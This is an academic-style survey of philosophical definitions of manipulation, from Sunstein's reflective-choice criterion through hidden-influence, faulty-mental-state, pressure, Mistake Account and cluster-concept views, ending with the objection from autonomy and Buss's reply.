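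One might object that Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed, and that reasoning is supposed to guide people toward what they really have reason to do. This would fit Claudia Mills's remark, which Gorin quotes, that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and pass off bad ones as good. Gorin replies that good reasons can work as levers just as well as bad ones, and that someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better. He gives two examples.

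In Gorin's case Trust Me, a man plans to tell you an egregious lie in two months but doubts that you will believe it. To gain your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, making true claims that you can easily verify, and criticizing other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, so he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks it plausible that the man was manipulating you each time he gave you a sound argument, and that you could reasonably say so if you read his journal a year later.

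In the other case, Candidate Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She cannot win if she openly makes this central to her platform. She asks polling experts what voters care about and, on every other issue, adopts the most popular position whether or not she supports it. She argues for these positions persuasively and wins. She then begins aggressively implementing environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies could also be the objectively correct ones, in which case people who voted for her because of her platform acted on good reasons.

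Sunstein has a reasonable answer to both counterexamples. The liar and the candidate each hide something that people would want to take into account, and it is doubtful that someone sufficiently engages your capacity to reflect if he keeps the most important fact from you. Gorin tries to block this answer in Trust Me by having the man leave the country, so that you will never hear the lie and, he says, have no reason to withhold your trust. That is not very convincing, because you have reason to be wary of a man for as long as he plans to deceive you, even if by luck he never does. Green's voters have an even clearer reason to want to know what she will do in office. Sunstein's later wording of the criterion fits these cases better still, since he says that trickery and covert influence also fail to respect people's capacity for reflective choice.

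The case of Jacques is harder for Sunstein. James also hides his motive, but his arguments would be just as strong if Jacques knew about it. Knowing might lead Jacques to check them more carefully, but we can suppose that he already checked them as carefully as anyone could. If this is still manipulation, then an influence can be manipulative even when it engages a person's reflection as fully as possible. Sunstein's best reply may be that James does not manipulate his cousin but does something worse through honest argument. This is not absurd, since our horror at James's aim may be affecting how we describe his method.

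### What "bypassing" could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trilemma that the counterexamples create for anyone who defines manipulation by its effect on reasoning. Taken strictly, bypassing means producing behavior with no input from rational deliberation. Hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising would do this if they worked as well as people imagine, but according to the encyclopedia they almost certainly do not. Appeals to unconscious motives, which the philosopher Eric Cave calls "motive manipulation", could also be included. But none of Irving's ten tactics shuts out Tonya's deliberation completely, so on this reading none would be manipulation.

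In a loose sense, bypassing means introducing any non-rational influence into someone's deliberation. That includes guilt trips and flattery, but also wearing a suit to an interview, appealing to the Golden Rule and showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does.

The remaining option is to widen the notion of reason so that some appeals to emotion count as rational persuasion. This has independent support, since many philosophers reject a sharp separation of reason from emotion. It also explains another of Barnhill's cases, in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Over a weekend, her father tells her repeatedly that she did wrong and should return the money. She feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill does not consider this manipulation, because the guilt is appropriate, whereas in the Brazil case Mike makes her feel guiltier than he himself thinks she should. But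 the definition then depends on which emotions are appropriate, which is very close to the question it was supposed to answer.

Sunstein's "sufficiently" appears to avoid these counterexamples. It lets partial failures of reflection count, so the criterion covers Irving's tactics, and it allows some non-rational influence, so the suit and the flirting don't count as manipulative. Whether this solves the problem depends on what has to be sufficient. If it is just the amount of reflection, relative to what the decision needs, the criterion can explain why the smell of cookies is acceptable in a bakery but not in a house for sale.

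It cannot explain the difference between Janice's two weekends in the same way. Both decisions matter, both depend on guilt, and she might spend equally long thinking about each. She might even think less about the money, since she so obviously should return it. The weekends differ in whether the guilt suits the situation. Sunstein could say that reflection is sufficient only when suitable considerations guide it. He would then reach the right verdicts, but he would still need a theory of which considerations are suitable. Leaving "sufficiently" undefined is fair enough when the only doubt is how much reflection a decision needs, but failing to explain what kind of consideration should count is a larger gap.

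### From bypassing reason to damaging it

The idea that manipulation works against reason still has some appeal. Several philosophers have tried to keep it by saying that manipulators damage people's reasoning rather than bypass it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes three such definitions.

Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. This handles the innocent cases well. The parent who appeals to the Golden Rule uses a feeling, but it improves the boy's deliberation, and a flirtatious invitation need not make anyone's deliberation worse. Mike's talk of sickness and fear distorts Janice's view of a trip, while guilt about stolen money helps her to see what she did. However, because Hanna requires non-rational means, his definition excludes James and the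 man in Trust Me, who use sound or at least powerful arguments. It also excludes Gorin's case of a doctor who exploits a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that her own considered judgments support. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, but the frame offsets the depression's effect on her reasoning and so does not make it worse.

Gorin's later definition (2018) is designed to cover manipulators who use good reasons. He describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", which he says need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. On a natural reading, an influence tracks reasons if the influencer would change or abandon it after finding that the reasons were bad. The man in Trust Me gives sound advice only because it builds trust, and James would presumably have used a worse argument if it had been more likely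 to convince his cousin.

Many honest persuaders are just as indifferent to reasons. Suppose the charity worker who approaches Valerie works on commission. He tells her true and relevant things about people in need, but he thinks only about his pay and would read out any script that brought in money. It would be strange to say that he manipulates her, even if he isn't admirable. One could reply that the charity chose his script because the reasons in it are good, so the process as a whole is guided by reasons even though he is not. But that reply doesn't cover a freelance fundraiser who wrote a truthful script himself because it sells. One could also insist on the word "deliberately", since the fundraiser doesn't intend to miss the reasons and merely doesn't care about them. But then Candidate Green wouldn't count as manipulative either, because she doesn't care about them any more than he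 does. *Interpersonal Manipulation* takes a related approach. It defines manipulation by the manipulator's grounds for choosing a particular means of influence, and treats any violation of the norms for beliefs or emotions as a side effect.

Massimo Renzo (2025) offers the most developed of these definitions. In his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, in order to induce her to fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo insists that the manipulator uses the person's rational faculties and does not bypass them. This fits both the voters who draw an inference from Jones's Bible quotations and Trust Me, where every piece of good advice is a step toward getting you to believe a lie. The clause about wrong reasons covers the depressed patient,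 provided that she makes the right decision because of the doctor's phrasing.

That clause may make the definition count some innocent cases as manipulation again. The candidate in the good suit would be glad if it tipped the decision, and an interviewer who chose the best applicant because of a suit would be doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo could answer that the candidate is not trying to make the interviewer reason badly. But Mike is not trying to make Janice reason badly either, since he only wants her to stay at home and save her money. If knowingly relying on her bad reasoning is enough to make his influence manipulative, the candidate's influence may be manipulative too. Renzo's definition also has trouble with the parent who buys the phone, because her son has given her a new reason, peace and quiet, and she responds to it well.

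### Which reasons count

To decide whether someone has tracked, damaged or fallen short of reasons, we need to know which reasons are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among the candidates, and says these definitions are hard to evaluate until their defenders choose between them. The choice can change whether an influence counts as manipulation. If the relevant reasons are those that follow from a person's own beliefs and values, Jacques responded to his reasons faultlessly and James did not manipulate him. If they are the reasons that hold whatever Jacques believes, he probably made a terrible mistake and James led him into it. But then we would have to settle whether a life without God is worth living before we could establish that James is a manipulator.

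Moral reasons raise a separate problem. In a fictional case, Barnhill imagines the adviser Karl Rove telling President George W. Bush, truthfully, that decisions that look tough will help him win reelection. Bush wants to win, so he approves torture and an invasion. Rove's appeal to his self-interest helps lead him to fall far short of what morality requires. Barnhill considers this ordinary persuasion by information and advice, even if the advice is bad. If she is right, leading someone away from their moral reasons is not enough for manipulation. If only prudential reasons counted, Rove's influence would not be manipulative, but neither would that of a man who uses a groundless guilt trip to stop his sister from doing something generous at her own expense.

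Whether someone has made a person reason worse also depends on the standard of reasoning used for comparison. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), object that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. The interviewer who likes a good suit has gone wrong by the standard of a perfect reasoner, but not by the standard of how interviewers normally think, and by that second standard the candidate has not made her reasoning worse. They propose their own test, with one condition about whether the reason offered is suitable and another about honesty, but "suitable" needs the same kind of explanation as "sufficient".

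A definition could avoid some of these choices by relying on what the influencer believes. James would be a manipulator if he privately thought that his cousin had every reason to go on living, and nobody would have to decide whether he was right. Barnhill takes this approach to Janice's two weekends when she asks whether Mike himself regards the guilt as excessive. But such a definition would excuse sincere people too easily. Dr. Rasmussin believes that Ms. Jackson should not have the treatment, so he does not think he is leading her to the wrong decision when he tells her that 10 percent of patients die.

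## Rival definitions of manipulation

Sunstein, like Hanna, Gorin and Renzo, identifies manipulation by what happens to a person's reasoning. Other philosophers identify it by the secrecy of the influence, by a fault that the manipulator puts into someone's mind, or by the pressure the manipulator applies. A few doubt that any single feature identifies it.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the shortest definition, that manipulation is hidden influence. Influence is hidden only if people don't notice it and couldn't easily notice it. A reader who skims past the word "advertisement" above an article doesn't realize that a company is trying to sell him something, but he could easily have found out, so the influence isn't hidden.

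The definition fits misdirection, gaslighting, and the framing effects and subliminal messages that people rarely detect. If Tonya realized that Irving was gaslighting her, she would probably stop relying on him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definition also compellingly explains how manipulation works against reason, since nobody can examine an influence that escapes her attention. Under this definition, as under Sunstein's criterion, the same words can manipulate one person and not another. A surgeon's talk of survival rates may be a hidden influence on most patients but not on a psychologist who studies framing. That doesn't seem to count against the definition, because tricks tend to stop working on people who know them.

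Guilt trips and nagging remain the main difficulty for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because people usually notice them. Werner (2024) reports in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Susser and his coauthors reply that open influence is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Neither label suits a teenager who asks for a phone forty times. His parent learns nothing new about phones from the fortieth request, so it isn't persuasion. It isn't coercion either if the parent could put up with another month of nagging, because that leaves an acceptable alternative. The philosopher Alan Strudler makes the safer claim that changing someone's behavior through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it is sufficient for manipulation. He allows that there may be other kinds.

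Two philosophers instead define manipulation by how it hides the manipulator's intentions. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about those intentions. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure his intentions and make them deniable. Shakespeare's Iago fits both definitions. Othello knows that Iago is influencing him, since they talk constantly, but he takes Iago for a friend who is trying to help.

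A case from Joel Rudinow's paper, retold by Barnhill, is much harder for this view. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife starts to seduce him. He accuses her of doing it only to keep him at home, and she admits it at once. Rudinow and Barnhill both regard this as manipulation, though the wife hides nothing. Bělohrad replies that she can be so explicit only because she is certain her husband won't be able to resist. This explains why her honesty doesn't spoil the plan, but it doesn't obviously show that she isn't manipulating him.

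Whitfield's idea of deniability fits guilt trips better than nagging. Janice's father can always say he was only telling her how worried he was, but a teenager who denied wanting a phone would defeat the purpose of nagging for one. The idea may also cover too much. Cohen observes that no general norm requires people to disclose their intentions, and a buyer who conceals how badly he wants a house is not obviously manipulating the seller.

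### Faulty mental states

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle starts from the idea that manipulators lead people astray. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, and defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone's levers further from those settings. If the attempt succeeds, the victim has a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that falls short of the standard proper to it.

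Beliefs, desires and emotions each have their own standard. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to their situation. Desires should fit a person's beliefs about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to facts only as much as their relevance warrants. A liar tries to make others fall short of the standard for beliefs, and so does someone who floods a discussion with true but irrelevant facts.

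Noggle illustrates the manipulation of desires with a story about B. F. Skinner's students, who agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If this really was conditioning, Skinner came to want to move without believing that he had any reason to. For emotions, Noggle imagines that Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel chose last time, but he sulks because he wants Chinese food again. Gretel already knows what he wants, so she learns nothing from the sulking, and Hansel is using it to make his preference count for more than it should.

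On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the person, so no method is manipulative in itself. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves, is not manipulating the listener. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs is treating her, though Skinner's students used the same technique to manipulate him. Cohen rejects the account but thinks it may be the most compelling one available, because it can distinguish innocent non-rational influence from the manipulative kind.

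Claudia Mills's definition, published a year before Noggle's, is narrower. In her view, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Iago does this when he gets Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of adultery. Barnhill objects that a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house gives no reasons at all. Mills could reply that the visitors feel at home and mistake the feeling for evidence about the house. That reply might explain the cookies, but not the case of Skinner, who did not have to take anything as a reason. Noggle says that such manipulators have left the practice of offering reasons altogether.

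Cohen's counterexamples to Noggle describe people who are manipulated without going astray. In one, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, which would greatly benefit Daphne. Gabby is indifferent between D and another option, A. Daphne persuades her with reasonable arguments to choose B, then to switch to C, and finally to switch to D. Gabby never reasons badly and ends up with something she was content with from the start, but Cohen thinks Daphne has used her as a pawn. Noggle can reply that he counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, and Daphne's interest in the outcome is relevant to how closely Gabby should check her arguments.

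The other case is harder to answer. A beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for help. The father often gives to charity but would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Now his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and it would be embarrassing to eat expensive chocolates in front of a poor man. He gives, in accordance with his own values. Noggle's 1996 article sets aside cases in which someone alters the victim's circumstances rather than the victim herself, which he compares to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. But the beggar mostly waits and alters very little. Noggle may do better to deny that this is manipulation, since it is sensible to ask for help when people are most likely to give it, though that will not satisfy readers who find the beggar's calculation distasteful.

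Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. If Mike secretly gave Janice ecstasy to make her agree to stay home, her emotions and reasoning would fall short of the ideal, but Barnhill would not call this manipulation. She therefore requires the influence to be direct. She also excludes plain lies and intimidation that overpowers someone's will, as when a stranger at a clearance sale grabs the same coat as you and growls that you will be sorry if you don't let go. She admits that these exclusions may look ad hoc.

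Barnhill's most disputed amendment concerns self-interest. When President Bush takes Karl Rove's advice, he feels too little guilt and too much ambition. He falls well short of the ideals for emotion, but Barnhill does not think Rove manipulates him. Her 2014 definition therefore says that the person must fall short in ways that typically don't serve the person's self-interest, or that probably don't serve it in the present context. The part about context covers a variation in which Rove secretly works for Bush's opponent and stirs up Bush's malice toward a rival from Princeton so that voters will notice it and desert Bush. Barnhill thinks cold competitive malice usually helps a politician, but here it harms Bush.

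Sunstein objects that a salesman can manipulate a customer into a purchase she goes on to enjoy. Barnhill's definition partly avoids this objection because it includes the word "typically". It depends on whether giving in to that sort of influence usually serves people's interests. Giving in to a salesman's flattery usually doesn't, so the happy customer was still manipulated. In the workshop draft, Barnhill considers requiring that victims act against their own best interests, but she rejects the idea because a nurse can manipulate a stubborn heart patient into taking his medicine by flirting with him.

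But the word "typically" also creates a problem. Suppose health officials deliberately make smokers more afraid than the evidence warrants. Whether the campaign counts as manipulation then depends on whether we describe its effect as excessive fear, which is usually bad for people, or as excessive fear of cigarettes, which is usually good for smokers. Sunstein seems right in his underlying point that whether an influence benefits someone is a poor guide to whether it is manipulative. If Barnhill dropped the clause, she would need another explanation of Rove's advice. She might say that Rove gave Bush accurate information and that Bush's own ambition supplied the motive.

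### Whose standards decide

On Noggle's account, Hansel's sulking is manipulative only if Hansel knows Gretel's preference should matter more this time. If he sincerely thinks his wishes always come first, he is selfish but not manipulative.

Noggle considers three standards for judging a person's mental states: what is really ideal for her, what she thinks is ideal, and what the influencer thinks is ideal for her. He doubts that anyone can supply an objective standard for whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He prefers the influencer's standard to the victim's for two reasons. It makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a man who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. It also means that influencers can always tell whether they are manipulating someone, and a rule against manipulation would make little sense if they could not.

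On Noggle's account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate his listeners, and neither does an advertiser who believes his own advertisements. Gillian Brock raised the advertiser case as an objection, but Noggle accepts both conclusions. He compares the sincere advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat and isn't lying, because he believes it. He adds that a sincere racist may well be worse than a manipulative one, because the sincere racist holds the beliefs he spreads.

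Werner gives two examples that make these conclusions harder to accept. In the first, a racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group, meaning to frighten her and stop her from thinking clearly, because he sincerely believes that she ought to be submissive. In the second, a man named Egon values only the satisfaction of his own desires and is convinced that other people's minds are in ideal condition when they serve those desires. He lies to people and plays on their emotions whenever it suits him, but by Noggle's definition he never manipulates anyone, because he never tries to move them away from what he considers their ideal state. Psychologists routinely describe people with such traits as manipulative.

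One could reply that Egon's opinions aren't really about what is ideal for other people. Noggle would then have to say how far an influencer must put himself in another person's position before his opinions count. Werner argues that no such requirement can make the account both plausible and definite if it still doesn't matter whether the influencer's opinions are valid. Egon presumably knows that other people don't share his ideals, so we could hold him to theirs. But that would bring back the victim's standard, which Noggle had good reasons to avoid.

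Jason Hanna argues for an objective standard, which gives the expected verdicts on Egon and the principal but odd ones in other cases. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's suspicion would have been correct and his jealousy perhaps appropriate. Iago's scheming would then look much less like manipulation, though he would have planned and done exactly the same things. The standard also implies that a mother who sincerely overestimates the dangers of flying, and frightens her son out of a trip, is manipulating him without knowing it.

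Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her draft specifies the manipulator's ideals, while her 2014 definition refers only to "ideals". Part of the inconsistency may arise because people want to say two different things. "She acted manipulatively" accuses someone, and seems to depend on what she was trying to do. "He was manipulated" describes what happened to the victim, so an objective standard suits it better. This distinction would explain the split verdict on the frightened son, but Egon remains a problem for Noggle, since most people would want to accuse Egon of acting manipulatively too.

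### Pressure short of coercion

Nagging is hard to fit under the definitions so far, but pressure accounts treat it as a model case of manipulation. Faden, Beauchamp and King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient does not take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but he agrees because refusing would be awkward and he wants a good relationship with her. She has not persuaded him, but she has not coerced him either, because he could have refused without great difficulty. Joel Feinberg similarly puts manipulation on a spectrum of force that runs from outright compulsion through coercion to persuasion, enticement and simple requests.

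Mild pressure alone cannot make an influence manipulative. An electricity company's late fee puts some pressure on customers, but few people would call it manipulative. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver exclude such cases by holding that an influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince someone that an act fits her own rational assessment, and instead deliberately presses on what he takes to be the manipulable features of her motivation. The late fee gives customers an ordinary cost to consider, whereas a doctor who shows displeasure to sway a patient works on the patient's wish to be liked.

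Most of these writers claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure, so subliminal messages don't refute them, though they do show that pressure can't be a complete definition. Cohen argues that even manipulative pressure does not fall between persuasion and coercion on a single scale. He imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes to toy with people and offers you a million dollars for the shoes. You might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat, yet the threat is normally coercion, while Cohen calls the offer manipulative. Kligman and Culver seem to get this wrong, because they define coercion by incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

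Defenders could reply that only threats and other losses count as pressure, not offers. But Cohen also argues that withdrawing encouragement from someone can affect her at least as strongly as withdrawing welfare support, though people are more likely to describe the first as manipulative and the second as coercive. If he is right, the kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. Defenders of the pressure account would then have to specify which kinds are manipulative, and Kligman and Culver's appeal to "manipulable features" comes close to assuming the answer.

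### Trickery and pressure as mistakes

In 1978, Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which combines the two main kinds. This definition covers most of Irving's tactics, but joining the two kinds with "or" doesn't explain why we call both manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation mixes deception with coercion, but some manipulation involves only one of them, such as peer pressure without any lies.

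Marcia Baron looks for the common element in the manipulator's character. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when, how much and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little to influence others, such as letting a drunk friend drive home without trying to stop him. But excess isn't always manipulative, since a man who keeps giving sound arguments to someone who has asked him to stop goes too far without manipulating her. Michael Klenk also defines manipulation by the manipulator's state of mind, specifically carelessness about reasons.

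Noggle's 2025 book proposes a more specific definition, the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while manipulative pressure induces an akratic choice, in which the person acts against her own better judgment.

In a 2020 article that Cohen summarizes, Noggle distinguishes three ways that pressure can succeed. An offer may be so good that accepting it becomes a person's best option, or a threat so bad that giving in becomes her least bad option. In both cases she responds sensibly to what the other person has done. Manipulative pressure succeeds only because she gives a small incentive or penalty more influence than its size deserves. A parent makes this mistake if she believes that keeping her child off the phone is worth another evening of nagging, but buys the child a phone anyway to get some quiet.

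The proposal explains why trickery and pressure might both be forms of manipulation, and it fits many real cases of people giving in to sulking and nagging. But it depends heavily on akrasia, and Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether that part will prove convincing.

Cohen, who is responding to the 2020 version of Noggle's Mistake Account, doubts that it covers all manipulation. He returns to Barnhill's camping trip, where the reluctant parent gives in once the children have cheered. Giving in is rational, even wise, but Cohen sees a clear case of manipulation by pressure. Noggle could follow Barnhill and treat this as manipulating a situation, which needs a different account. The Mistake Account would then no longer unify all manipulation, as Noggle had proposed it to do.

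In another of Cohen's cases, you can't decide between two options, though everyone who knows you can see that you will choose the first and that it is best by your own standards. A friend worries that you will miss the chance, so he rushes and irritates you until you shout that you will take the first option. Cohen says that the friend manipulated you without causing a mistake. Noggle could reply that if the friend made you more anxious than the deadline justified, he gave you a faulty mental state, even though you chose well.

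Cohen's broadest doubt is whether yielding to pressure that seems out of proportion is a mistake at all. He thinks living with other people requires some readiness to be swayed, partly because others may see things they cannot explain at the time. A person who never gave in without a sufficient argument would not be a model of rationality. This is persuasive about many small concessions between friends, but less so about the parent who buys the phone and regrets it. Akrasia therefore probably explains some manipulative pressure but not all of it.

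### Manipulation without a strict definition

Felicia Ackerman concluded in 1995 that no list of conditions can define manipulation. In her view, deceptiveness, shrewdness, ulterior motives, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses are all related to manipulation, but none is necessary or sufficient. She thought some combinations of them are sufficient, but that we cannot say precisely which. Barnhill finds this view tempting, though she offers a definition of her own.

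Cohen calls manipulation a cluster concept and gives ten criteria for it. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it comes to a typical case. They include the kind and the intensity of the influencer's intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, and a lack of transparency. Cohen also considers the effect on the target, whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake, whether it makes the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little influence one would normally expect in the situation.

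Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that a metaphor unites the criteria for manipulation. Rational persuasion and other influence are so mixed in ordinary conversation, Cohen argues, that we cannot find manipulation by separating them. Instead we perceive it when the features of an influence change enough that we see one person as operating another like a machine. Noggle's levers draw on the same image, but Noggle uses it only to illustrate a definition, while Cohen considers it part of what the word means. The metaphor also explains why Cohen does not count every lie as manipulation. A grumpy man who falsely tells a stranger that he has no idea where the market is, just to be left alone, is ignoring the stranger's mind rather than operating it.

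This approach works best where small details change whether an act counts as manipulation. Cohen describes David, who wants to go out with a friend of Dina's. Dina asks him whether she should go to a party, and he tells her truthfully that she would meet people there who could help her career. He is thinking about her friend, who might come along. Cohen doesn't regard this as manipulation. In a second version, David knows that Dina is attracted to him and gives her the same good advice without being asked. Cohen thinks this is manipulation. A definition based only on David's reasons and motives would probably treat the two conversations alike.

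However, Cohen's account gives little guidance in a dispute. If one of Janice's friends thinks her father is working her like a machine and another thinks he is only a worried parent, they can use Cohen's criteria to decide what to discuss, but not how much weight to give each criterion. Since no single feature is necessary for manipulation on this account, it is also hard to imagine a case that would refute it. Cohen can answer that the stricter definitions have the same problem less obviously, because we need some prior sense of what manipulation is to apply words such as "relevant" and "appropriate". That is a fair reply to Noggle and Barnhill, but their definitions at least commit them to verdicts that others can test.

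Others do without a definition for practical purposes. Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without one. In a 2022 essay, Barnhill recommends finding the feature of an influence that leads people to call it manipulative, and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

### Seven cases compared

The table below applies these accounts to seven cases. "Own" marks a verdict that the account's author gives, at least for that general kind of influence. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions. Noggle's own verdicts come from his encyclopedia entry, which discusses the family of views that includes his 1996 definition. Most of Cohen's come from his list of things that "manipulation" can refer to, which includes framing information, guilt trips and wearing someone down.

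The pressure account does not settle whether influence without pressure is manipulative, because its defenders allow for other kinds of manipulation. The last case is the freelance fundraiser who wrote a truthful script because it sells. Cohen's verdict on the interview clothes needs a qualification. His book opens with an ordinary morning full of small manipulations, including choosing clothes to impress possible collaborators, but he later says that dressing up for an interview is normally just dressing appropriately. The accounts differ most on nagging, which is one of the most familiar examples of manipulation, although only the pressure account unconditionally classes it as such.

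| Case | Reflective choice | Hidden influence | Hidden intention | Faulty mental state (Noggle 1996) | Pressure | Mistake Account (Noggle 2025) | Cluster concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal message | Yes (own) | Yes | Yes, if the film seems only to entertain | Yes, if it creates a desire that doesn't fit her beliefs | No verdict | Yes, on the same condition | Clear case |
| "Your risk will triple" | Yes, mildly (own) | Yes, if readers can't easily spot the frame | Yes, if officials pretend only to inform | Yes, if officials think the alarm excessive | No verdict | Yes, if the alarm is excessive | Possibly (own) |
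| Gaslighting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (own) | No verdict | Yes | Clear case |
| Guilt trip | Yes (own) | No, if she notices it | No, if his aim is plain | Yes (own) | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or she acts against her better judgment | Possibly (own) |
| Nagging | Only if it wears down her reflection | No | No | Doubtful (own) | Yes | Yes, if she gives in against her better judgment | Possibly (own) |
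| Interview clothes | No | No, if she expects them | No | Only if he means to mislead her | No verdict | Only if they mislead her | Normally not (own) |
| Good reasons offered with indifference | No | No | Only if he pretends to care | No | No verdict | No | Weak case |

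## The objection from autonomy

People who think manipulation is wrong often say that it interferes with autonomy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even more of them probably assume this. Medical ethicists rely on the idea when they treat consent obtained by manipulation as invalid. One attraction of this explanation is that it applies even when the victim ends up no worse off. Janice's father meant well and may have saved her money by talking her out of Brazil, but he may still have wronged her.

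The argument has four steps. A person governs her own life only if she chooses by her own assessment of the reasons for and against her options. A manipulator replaces or distorts that assessment. Her choice is therefore less her own than it would otherwise have been. Other people have a strong moral reason not to do this to her, so manipulating her is at least pro tanto wrong. When Janice cancels her trip, she is responding to a danger that her father exaggerated and guilt that he produced, so her decision reflects his view of the trip more than hers.

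Sunstein describes the loss in two ways. Manipulators make a person an instrument of another's will, and they lead her to decide without sufficiently assessing the costs and benefits on her own terms. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) groups manipulation with lies and paternalistic coercion because all three deprive people of agency. The second loss can occur without the first, since someone who decides in a hurry may assess the costs badly without being anybody's instrument. Which description matters more depends on what autonomy is.

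### What autonomy requires

On one conception, autonomy requires critical self-reflection, the ability to examine one's beliefs and desires and to keep or revise them. The clearest threat to autonomy in this sense is hidden influence, including subliminal messages and most framing effects. A guilt trip is less obviously a threat if its target recognizes it and thinks hard about it.

*Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* defends a narrow version of this conception. Its main example is Ross Jeffries, a pickup artist in Neil Strauss's book *The Game*. Jeffries asks an uninterested waitress questions that revive her memories of sexual attraction. He uses a hypnotic technique to link those feelings to certain gestures and touches, then makes the gestures until she feels attracted to him. The paper's principle, modest motive autonomy, is that people should not threaten others' capacity to add,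 drop or reorder their motives through reflection. It is modest because an autonomous person need not have acquired all her motives rationally, as long as nobody has thrust motives on her in ways that evade or overwhelm this capacity.

Jeffries violates the principle, but an ordinary seducer who finds out what a woman likes and pretends to be like that does not, because he gives her beliefs that, if true, would be reasons to want him. By the same reasoning, Iago doesn't seem to violate it either. Othello's jealousy responds to his beliefs about Desdemona, so Iago has deceived him without bypassing his rationality in the paper's sense. A principle this narrow can explain what is wrong with conditioning, but it explains what is wrong with very little of what people usually call manipulation.

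Joseph Raz's conception of autonomy is broader. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he holds that an autonomous life requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. Coercion and manipulation both violate independence because they subject one person's will to another's. Iago, Jeffries and Janice's father all seem to violate it in this way. Independence also explains why it matters that a person was behind the influence. Suppose two investors lose their savings on the same worthless shares, one because she misread a report and the other because her broker lied. They were equally mistaken about the shares, but only the second was subject to someone else's will.

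Raz needs to say which influences subject a person's will to someone else's. A friend who persuades Janice to visit Portugal instead of Brazil also changes what she does, but doesn't manipulate her. If independence means the absence of coercion and manipulation, then "manipulation violates independence" is true by definition and doesn't explain why manipulation is wrong. His remark that manipulation "perverts" decisions doesn't help without an account of how people ought to reach them, so his account of independence probably has to draw on the other conceptions of autonomy.

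Autonomy could also mean being able to reach one's own ends. The traveler at the fork has freely decided to go to Pinsk, and the man's lie sends her to Minsk instead. On this conception, most harmful deception, including the banks' letters about overdraft protection, reduces autonomy. But some manipulation steers people to options they were content with anyway. Gabby never minded the option Daphne steered her to, so Daphne doesn't keep her from anything she was trying to achieve.

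DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, combine parts of all these conceptions. Roughly, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, has sufficient understanding, is sufficiently free of controlling influences, and decided, or could have decided, in light of her own values. Manipulators can interfere with her understanding or control her. But she needs only enough understanding and enough freedom from control, and Janice may well have both, since she knows what canceling the trip means and could have refused. If she does, her father manipulated her into an action that was still autonomous.

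### Buss's two arguments

The philosopher Sarah Buss made the best-known case against the objection in "Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons" (2005). She concludes that our duties not to manipulate or deceive each other have "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Her first argument is that manipulators do not deprive people of the ability to choose and usually depend on it, as Iago depends on Othello to draw conclusions and act on them. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler 2012) reconstructs the argument as it applies to deception. Someone chooses autonomously as long as his choice seems justified to him, given his situation. The victim of a lie can still choose in this way, so the lie leaves his autonomy intact and must be wrong for some other reason.

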